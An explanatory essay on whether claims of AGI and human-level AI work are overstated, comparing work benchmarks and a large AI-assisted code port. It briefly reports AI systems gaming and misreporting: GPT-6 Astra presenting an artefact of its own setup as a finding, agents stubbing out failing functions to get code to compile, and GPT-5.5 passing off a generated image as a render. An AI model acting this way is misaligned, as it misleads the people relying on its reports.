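# Are Claims That AI Can Do Human-Level Work Overstated, and How Can They Be Checked?

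## What does it mean to say that AI works at human level?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), researchers and people who write about it online often make capability claims, which are statements that an AI system can do a task, a job or a whole class of work. The boldest is that AI now works at human level. People who make this claim usually use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but people have never agreed on a test for it.

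On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The post had more than ten million views by the next morning (The Next Web, 2026). The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Whether they were right depends a good deal on how one interprets their claims.

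### One phrase, four claims

When people say that AI has reached human level, they may mean that it has done some task once, that it does the task reliably, that it does a whole job without supervision, or that it can replace most of the people in an occupation. People easily shift from one meaning to another because a striking piece of finished work looks like evidence for all four.

OpenAI said at the launch that Astra could draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which a US employer reports a worker's yearly pay. A live demonstration without mistakes would show that Astra can do the task. But an accountant may prepare 300 returns in a season, and the firm needs to know how many Astra would get right, including harder ones, such as the return of a client who had two employers and moved between states. At a success rate of 95%, 15 returns would be wrong. Since nobody would know in advance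 which ones, somebody would have to check all 300, which would use up part of the time saved.

Tax returns are also only part of an accountant's job, so an AI that can prepare one may still be unable to do the whole job. An accountant chases a client for a missing receipt, notices freelance income that the client forgot to mention, decides how to treat an expense where the rules are unclear, and answers a letter from the tax office eighteen months later. Errors add up over the course of such work. If a task has ten steps, and each has an independent 95% chance of going right, the whole task will be free of errors only about 60% of the time unless someone catches the mistakes.

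Whether AI replaces workers also depends on price, on who is liable for mistakes, and on whether clients will accept the arrangement, but it does not require an AI that can do the whole job. If drafting tax returns fills most of an accountant's week and software takes over the drafting, one accountant may be able to do work that used to occupy three. The firm might then employ fewer accountants, or take on more clients, without letting the AI work unsupervised. Accountants could therefore lose jobs even if AI cannot run an accounting practice, so job losses alone do not prove that AI can do an accountant's job.

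Some people have tried handing a whole business over to an AI. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on Astra and the AGI dispute from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes one attempt. An AI ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own, fell behind on the rent, approved requests for leave without question and lost $62,000 in the first four months. This is only one shop, and many new shops run by people lose money too. But the failures Huxiu listed were failures of judgement in managing the shop, which no test of single tasks would have revealed.

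### Models, agents and what surrounds them

A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces text or instructions. An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser, a command line or office software. Much of the excitement about Astra concerned its work as an agent. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Brockman praising its ability to "zip through spreadsheets, fill out forms, and navigate across web pages".

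A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. It can change results a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the testers' standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. More scaffolding can also make results worse. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that some of the written "skills" OpenAI had built up during the year to guide its models now made Astra perform worse. A statement about what a model can do is therefore incomplete without a description of the software the model was working in.

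ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. A benchmark score is usually an average over many tasks, whereas reliability is how often a system succeeds when someone repeats the same task or a close variant of it. A model that scores 80% might get the same four-fifths of the tasks right every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them one time in five. An employer could plan around the first pattern by giving people the tasks the model fails, but would have to check all of the model's work under the second.

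Time horizon combines reliability with the length of the work. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, then estimate the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to a stated level, usually 50%. The hours measure the expert's time, and the model may take far more or less. At the 50% level, a twelve-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert twelve hours. People often take it to mean that the model works for twelve hours without a mistake, which is a much stronger claim. The horizon also shrinks as the required success rate rises. Huxiu's article on Astra gave a horizon of 12 hours at 50% but 70 minutes at 80%, and an accounting firm would want a success rate well above 80%.

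### Those who hold that AI has crossed the threshold

Brockman's position is looser than the headlines suggested. In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, which never came. He said it might have been the previous model, or it might be Astra or the next one, but "somewhere in there" AI would cross "most people's AGI threshold". The closest he came to a criterion was that the system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, whatever its internal mechanism. At the launch briefing, according to Axios, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft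 and had become more of a spiritual idea, or one about the company's mission.

The next day, in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), the education writer Stefan Bauschard interpreted Brockman as making a historical claim that people will look back and date the start of an era to about now. He distinguished this from a report that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI.

Huang's post was shorter. It replied to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built the OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had just called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". According to The Next Web, the rest of the post was about how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used and how many more were on the way. Fortune (2026) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. OpenAI had an incentive too. The Next Web's *OpenAI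 says it has overtaken Anthropic* noted that the launch came ahead of a planned stock market listing, but allowed that Brockman might be right and that ARC-AGI-3 gave the statement more support than such statements usually have. Such incentives are a good reason to want independent evidence, though they do not make a claim false.

The fullest argument that the threshold lies behind us came from academics, seven months before Astra. In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist: Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. "By reasonable standards", they wrote in a passage that Daily Nous quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, there are now artificial systems "that are generally intelligent". They did not propose a single test. As Erika Johnson of UC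 San Diego summarised the comment, they set out three tiers of evidence, much as one builds up a picture of a person's intelligence:

- The Turing-test tier asks for basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier asks for gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier asks for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve either.

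They judged that the leading language models already met the first two tiers, and they held that general intelligence does not require the third.

The comparison with humans is fair up to a point, since nobody denies that a colleague has general intelligence just because they haven't produced a scientific revolution. But the tiers concern intelligence, and a reader could accept the whole argument without concluding that an AI can hold down a job. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply, objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". This matters because people have come to associate "Artificial General Intelligence" with promises about labour and economics that were never part of "general intelligence".

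In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* two weeks after the launch, George Musser distinguished how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language itself, and had already argued in 2023, with Peter Norvig of Stanford, that it was here. By that standard, AGI existed well before Brockman's announcement. But a system can meet that standard while being poor at nearly everything, so meeting it is little evidence that the system can do human-level work.

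### "Jagged AGI"

On 9 November 2026, after trying Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.2, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, took a middle position in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). Unlike Brockman and Huang, he began by defining AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. He then said that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and "most actual jobs", in which using a computer is one task among many.

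Even by this limited standard, Mollick's verdict was "almost". Mollick found that Fable 5.2 still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This is an example of jagged ability, in which a model beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find no harder. The main weaknesses were now in taste and judgement, which are harder to describe than the simple errors and invented facts that had been the main problem before. For example, the model did not notice some faults in its own work until Mollick complained. Mollick also thought that "we are likely not there yet" with AI that consistently runs a business by itself.

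Mollick's definition requires AI to be good at most tasks, and he says this doesn't guarantee that it can do whole jobs. A reader who sees only the words "Jagged AGI" in a headline will miss that caveat and may think he is making a claim about employment.

### The critics

Specialists who responded to the Astra launch disputed the claim for different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age: "I'd be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities." Walsh expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned the concept of AGI itself. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and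 with what scaffolding. Johnson concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it against. That reasoning better supports the conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra has achieved it.

Two of the pioneers who popularised the idea of AGI were unconvinced for other reasons. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material than today's models need. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do alone. This is a criticism of Astra's creativity, but it is close to an endorsement of its work, since most of what an employer would ask for is to do what an expert does, faster.

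In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer rebuttal from before Astra, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made two main arguments against the *Nature* comment. The first is that people have redefined AGI. The term used to mean flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, but some now use it for high benchmark scores or for doing a large share of paid work. The second is that very different processes can produce the same output. Psychologists once trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they showed people, and the birds could do this with pictures they had never seen, but that does not prove that pigeons reason abstractly. Similarly, language models that rated the reliability of news sources often reached the same verdicts as human raters. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans tended to hold back, while the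 models still gave confident answers.

How much the second argument matters depends on which claim is at issue. An employer doesn't need accounting software to think as an accountant does, but does need it to handle a client whose affairs resemble nobody else's. A system that gives confident answers on thin evidence is dangerous in such cases. The news study is therefore a reason to test reliability on unusual cases, but it can't establish how those tests will turn out, especially for models built later.

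Another part of the rebuttal is now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were hard. In September 2026, according to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proof that one of its internal models had generated for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is too famous for the same objection to apply.

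### What happens when someone looks for a test

The AGI Society tried to supply what Brockman and Huang had left out. It compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, the Nilsson Employment Test, which assesses whether machines can do people's paid jobs, and recent benchmarks for agents.

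OpenAI reported very high scores on some measures, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the operation of a computer. The society accepted these as evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but it found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game, the oldest and best-known proposal, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which ran the puzzle test that Brockman advertised, said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

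The society also pointed out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and that OpenAI used Astra only afterwards, to formalise and verify the result. People who treat the two models as one credit a single product with the combined abilities of a company's whole range. The same mistake occurs on a smaller scale when someone supports "AI can do accountancy" with one model's exam score, another's spreadsheet and a third's handling of phone calls.

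### Why a vague claim is hard to refute

A claim can be refuted if some possible result would contradict it. "Astra completes 95 of these 100 tax returns without an error" would be false if a sixth return had an error, and anyone with the forms can look for one. "AGI has arrived" doesn't specify what would contradict it, so if Astra fails at some task, a defender can reply that people fail at it too, or that AGI never meant perfection.

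Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* TechSpot recalled that his reason then was the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. In September, his reason was Astra. If AGI existed in March, it can hardly have arrived in September, but neither statement named a threshold, so nobody could say which was mistaken. Brockman's claim is even harder to disprove because it spreads the date over a past, a present and a future model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term".

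Sceptics can use the same vagueness to avoid being proved wrong. Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, and if he is right, no single result could force a sceptic to concede. Chen and colleagues complained of hypotheses that "retreat before each new success", always predicting failure just beyond AI's latest achievement. After Astra, the research firm Forrester made a similar criticism of Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It observed that Marcus had dismissed Huang's post for offering "no evidence and no definitions", and had helped to write a definition, but then moved the debate to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

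Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and set a pass mark of eight, which they would count as strong evidence of generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, sets a more detailed standard. It compares an AI with the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, using the kinds of test that psychologists use on people, and reports a score from 0% to 100%. Both standards are open to dispute, but either can produce a result that the people who set it would not like.

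Different yardsticks also give different answers about the same model. Huxiu counted four incompatible ones: OpenAI's measures economic value, the researcher François Chollet's measures how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind's measures a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's measures how far AI speeds up research. OpenAI's bears most directly on work. Its charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson rightly objected that this builds in a judgement about what counts as valuable. But "autonomous" and "most" set a much higher bar than a good draft of a tax return, and one can begin to check whether AI systems meet it by giving them paid work and having people grade the results against a professional's. OpenAI has built its own benchmarks of economic work, one of which was missing from the Astra launch,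 as TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*.

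## How often does AI finish real work to a professional standard?

A direct way to check whether AI can do professional work is to give an AI agent a job that a client once paid a professional to do, and ask people whether the client should accept the result. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, published a test of this kind in October 2025. The highest success rate was 2.5% of jobs at the time and 15.8% by July 2026. In other researchers' tests, the best results range from no acceptable work at all to a 74% success rate. These figures are compatible because the tests differ in what the AI has to produce and in what counts as good enough.

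### Paid freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) took most of their tasks from finished freelance work. They hired 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past jobs for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable samples and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's deliverable. The professionals reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project. The average price was $633, but half of the projects cost $200 or less.

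The team left out some kinds of remote work, including jobs that involve physical work, such as local photography, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also left out tutoring, which requires talking to the client, project management, which requires a team, and back-end programming, which graders could not easily inspect in a web browser. Excluding back-end programming probably lowers the scores, since AI was already fairly good at software, while excluding tutoring and project management may raise them. The remaining jobs lean heavily towards work that people can look at or listen to.

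Three evaluators grade each AI deliverable. They read the brief, open the files and judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall below a professional standard.

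Evaluators in the original study agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree on about 94% of them. The team also audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success, which is more reassuring.

In October 2025 Manus, the best of six agents, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Clients had paid little for these, $1,720 out of $143,991 for the whole set. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

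By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the record to 4.17%, or ten projects. The next large rise came in July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. The testers had first published Fable 5's result as 16.1%, the figure in Import AI (2026). With a sample of this size, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 21%, but even 12% is far above the earlier record.

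Better testing conditions explain part of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three tests of work, noted that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July the agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer limit and more software too but still scored only about 4%, so those changes were not enough by themselves. The three July models worked under similar conditions, although Fable 5, which costs more to run, had a budget of $150 per project against $50 for the others. Most of the gap between 6.3% and 15.8% therefore probably comes from the models.

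A $150 attempt costs less than the median project did, but Fable 5 succeeded only about once in six attempts. As a rough estimate from the budgets, a client who used it for everything could spend up to $950 per acceptable deliverable, and would still have to work out which ones were acceptable. Using it only for the kinds of project at which it usually succeeds would make more sense.

The July results came before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so they cannot show whether Brockman was right about Astra. The 15.8% score is also a poor estimate of the limit of current AI, because the record had nearly quadrupled in about five months. Descriptions of this test go out of date quickly. For example, Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still put current scores in the low single digits after Fable 5 had passed 15%.

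### What separates a near miss from a finished job

One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted to see their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends, instead of its emerald-cut stone, which is roughly rectangular. The job was to make a new 3D model of the ring from a reference photo and a table of specifications, along with photorealistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than any earlier AI model had. But when the testers looked closely, they found it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone were simple rounded shapes that showed little effort.

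Fable 5's version of the new ring might have satisfied a person who wanted a rough idea, but a jeweller who had paid for a finished design would have had to remodel the prongs or send it back. The automation rate counts this as a failure, the same as an empty file, so the rate can stay low while the work gets much better. It can also rise suddenly once many near misses improve a little more.

An architecture project shows why graders have to open the files. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture should have been based on was misshapen and had no surface textures. The testers still rely on human graders partly because their automated judge passed far more of the new models' work than people did.

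Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, applied a similarly strict standard to its own work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch researcher Anson Ho proposed testing AI on tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the tests as models improve. In February 2026, AI failed every task he tried from his own job. Epoch then expanded the experiment, having six models attempt 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, but only one attempt and no human help.

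In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

Some rubric items are much easier than others, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI is two-thirds of the way to automating the work. Models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had more trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could carry out. A rubric score also does not show how much a missed item damages the rest of the work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on how much text they could generate (their token budget) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the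 missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Research like this can earn credit for working code, tidy data and clear prose even though its main conclusion is wrong. Somebody has to notice the mistake, run the experiment again and rewrite the conclusion, which could take most of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

Epoch did hand over one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. This is good evidence of useful ability, because the people who set the standard were willing to rely on the work. But if testers remove tasks when AI becomes good at them, the headline result will always make AI look less capable than the full range of work would.

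On the harder design task, however, Fable 5.1 produced a graphic cluttered with too much information, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. This fits Mollick's observation that AI's remaining weaknesses are often in taste and judgement.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1 in October. The models had improved by this measure but still fell short of Epoch's threshold for unsupervised work, and a pass-or-fail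 verdict does not show how much closer they came. Epoch is also a single research organisation with its own house style, so an employer with simpler needs might accept work that Epoch would send back.

### Tasks with clearer instructions

AI looks much stronger on GDPval, OpenAI's test of a wide range of office work. Experts wrote its 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a prospective client, using a price list and international health standards. In another, a government service representative answers an email about a retirement savings plan. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

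GPT-5.2 Pro held the top score in February 2026, when Brand and Burnham compared the tests. Experts preferred its work in 60% of cases, preferred the professional's in 26%, and called a tie in 14%. The usual headline figure of 74% combines the model's wins and ties. Two equally good professionals would beat each other about equally often, so the model did better than the people in this comparison. The result dates from well before GPT-6 Astra, and today's models would probably score higher.

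On the Remote Labor Index, an AI could also perform as well as a typical professional without scoring 100%, because a second freelancer would not match the first on every project. But an equally skilled freelancer should match or beat the first at least half the time, and a score of 15.8% is far below that.

GDPval also has weaknesses. OpenAI designed the test and its own model came first, so this was not an independent evaluation, meaning one that someone other than the model's developer designs, runs and grades. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier when the AI can look up what happened. Each task also comes with everything the AI needs, apart from what it can find on the web, so it does not have to work out which of a company's files are relevant.

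APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, makes that part harder. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the AI has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about unrelated clients. The tasks take experts about two hours on average. The best model in February 2026, Opus 4.6, scored 30%. The messy files may be one reason, but Mercor also deliberately revised tasks to make them hard for AI, and Brand and Burnham suspected that the software around the models lowered their scores. An AI grades the answers against a list of facts, so the 30% does not reflect human judgment of whether an employer would accept the work.

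*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT, is the broadest test. The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, kept those in which they estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and created specific examples of them. The July 2026 version covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, with more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models. The raters had experience in the relevant occupation and, according to the first version, did not know that AI had written the answers.

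Raters used a scale from 1 to 9 to predict how a manager would view each answer. A 7 means that the manager could use the answer without edits and that it meets the minimum requirements. An 8 means that it also matches the work of an average employee, and a 9 means that it is better. Across all the models, including small and old ones, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of the best models' answers scoring at least 7 rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so it does not cover any released in 2026.

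In the fuller results, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient and 49.7% were at least average, so only about 10% were minimally sufficient and no better. Most of the answers that a manager could use were at least as good as an average worker's. This does not support the headline Fortune ran when the preliminary results appeared in April, which said that AI was "still just 'minimally sufficient'" most of the time. Fortune's claim that AI rarely produced superior work was better supported, but "superior" here means better than the average worker, a standard that many competent employees would also miss half the time.

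The study's design gives stronger reasons for caution. Each task is a self-contained description of about 150 words, and the answer is limited to 700 words. One example asks for a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, coaching, job rotations and a plan for measuring the results. Raters estimated that this would take a week. An AI can outline such a programme in 700 words, but it cannot interview supervisors, negotiate with the union or find out whether anyone wants to take part. A rater may reasonably accept the outline, but that does not mean the AI has done a week's work.

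### Why the results differ

The best results on the five tests in the table come from different dates and models, so the last column does not rank the tests by difficulty.

| Test | Work | What the AI receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, averaging 29 hours | A brief and the necessary files | As good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
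| Epoch's automation reports | 11 tasks from a research institute | About a new employee's context | Epoch's standard for its own staff | No model passed (November 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks, averaging 7 hours | Instructions and any necessary files | Experts prefer the AI's work or call a tie | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in finance, consulting and law, averaging 2 hours | Instructions and many irrelevant files | Correct facts, as checked by an AI | 30% (Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
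| MIT study | 12,078 text tasks, mostly 1 to 10 hours | A description of about 150 words | Usable without edits | Over 70% on 1.5-hour tasks (leading models, third quarter of 2025) |

In February 2026, the best scores were 4% on the Remote Labor Index, 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval. Differences between models cannot explain this spread, because Opus 4.6 had the best score on both the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents.

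The form of the work probably matters more than its length. APEX-Agents tasks are shorter than those in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, but the best score on them was less than half the best score on GDPval. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people four times as long as the GDPval tasks, but they also differ in form. GDPval and the MIT study mostly require text and office documents, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index requires 3D models, animation and music, and many of its projects take a long time because they have many small details that all have to be right.

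Results also depend on the standard for accepting work, so the same deliverable could pass one test and fail another even if every grader is careful. An MIT rater reads a short answer and judges whether a manager could use it. A Remote Labor Index evaluator compares the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which makes flaws such as crude prongs easy to spot. A GDPval expert also sees a professional's work but only has to choose between the two, and may prefer an AI report that still contains a mistake that needs correcting. Epoch asks whether it would publish or use the work itself.

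### Long tasks and jagged ability

In software, AI usually succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and time horizons depend on this pattern. The pattern is much weaker in broader work. Mertens and colleagues found that when a task takes a person ten times as long, the AI's chance of producing a usable answer falls by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. The fall was not statistically significant in roughly half of the job families they studied. On the Remote Labor Index, success stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer.

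The 700-word limit may explain part of the MIT result, because it makes the answers to long and short tasks look alike. It cannot explain the result for freelance projects, where the AI has to deliver the whole job. Success there depends mostly on the kind of work. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that a skilled person can do quickly but current AI cannot. AI takes minutes to do some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A twelve-hour time horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to how well AI can do an architect's or a composer's work.

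This is an example of jagged ability in paid work, and it appears in the other tests too. In the MIT study, the share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the tasks covered only the written part of the job. In Epoch's testing, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

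Newer models are still uneven, each in its own way. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. A firm that chose it for its overall score might be disappointed when using it to write software. Newer models are also not always better than older ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 1.25% on the Remote Labor Index, behind much older systems, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

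### Work that the tests leave out

In all five tests, the AI receives an assignment, submits its work and is graded on it. No client changes their mind, and no colleague has promised something that conflicts with the brief. Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a first draft. An architect may discover in the second meeting that the client cares more about storage than the view, and may have to explain why a favourite idea would exceed the budget.

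Epoch's test comes closest to a real workplace, because the models can look through the kind of material a new employee would have. But each task ends after one attempt. An employee who has been there for a year remembers why the team abandoned an earlier method, knows which figures a colleague tends to get wrong, and has to deal with the results of last month's decisions. The AI-run shop in San Francisco got into trouble in this kind of continuous work, as its poor decisions added up over four months.

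Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could take over whole professions. With such scores, they expected people to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Many jobs could therefore change greatly while AI still failed Epoch's test.

Testing AI without other people can also make it look worse than it is in practice. A freelancer who is unsure about the prongs can send the client a sketch, but Fable 5 had to guess. A designer working with Fable 5 could have pointed out the problem and asked for another version, or fixed the prongs by hand in much less time than modeling the whole ring would take. The job would still count as a failure on the Remote Labor Index, even though the designer might have finished it hours sooner.

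## What does the use of AI in workplaces show?

By the end of 2026, software companies had finished some very large projects with AI and few engineers, but across the economy the effects of AI were small or hard to separate from other causes. If AI could do whole jobs at human level, and companies used it that way, the effects would be easy to see. Some firms would run an accounts department or a design studio for months with almost no staff. Profits would rise as wage bills fell, and employment would drop fastest in the occupations whose work AI does best.

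### Rewriting large programs

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In May 2026, its creator used AI to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust automatically rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once, much of the time using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

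Sumner was the only engineer on the port and was busy throughout. Sumner chose to translate the program as literally as possible rather than redesign it, and spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how patterns in the old code should look in Rust. Sumner tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with one another's work, so Sumner restricted the commands they could use. Later, when the task was to get the code to compile, agents substituted empty placeholders for functions that caused errors, and Sumner had to change the instructions again. Before accepting the new version, Sumner compared much of the old and new code side by side and made sure the tests were really running.

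Those tests are a large part of why the project worked. Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in. Whenever a test failed, the agents had something specific to fix. The finished version passed the whole suite but still had 19 known faults that the old one did not, all of which the team has since fixed. In one case, a step ran in the builds that developers use for testing but was missing from the builds that users get. Few other kinds of work can be checked so thoroughly by automatic tests, which can't be used, for example, to judge whether the prongs on a ring look right.

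Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product, but outsiders can check part of it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy. A replacement should ideally go unnoticed, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed" the switch.

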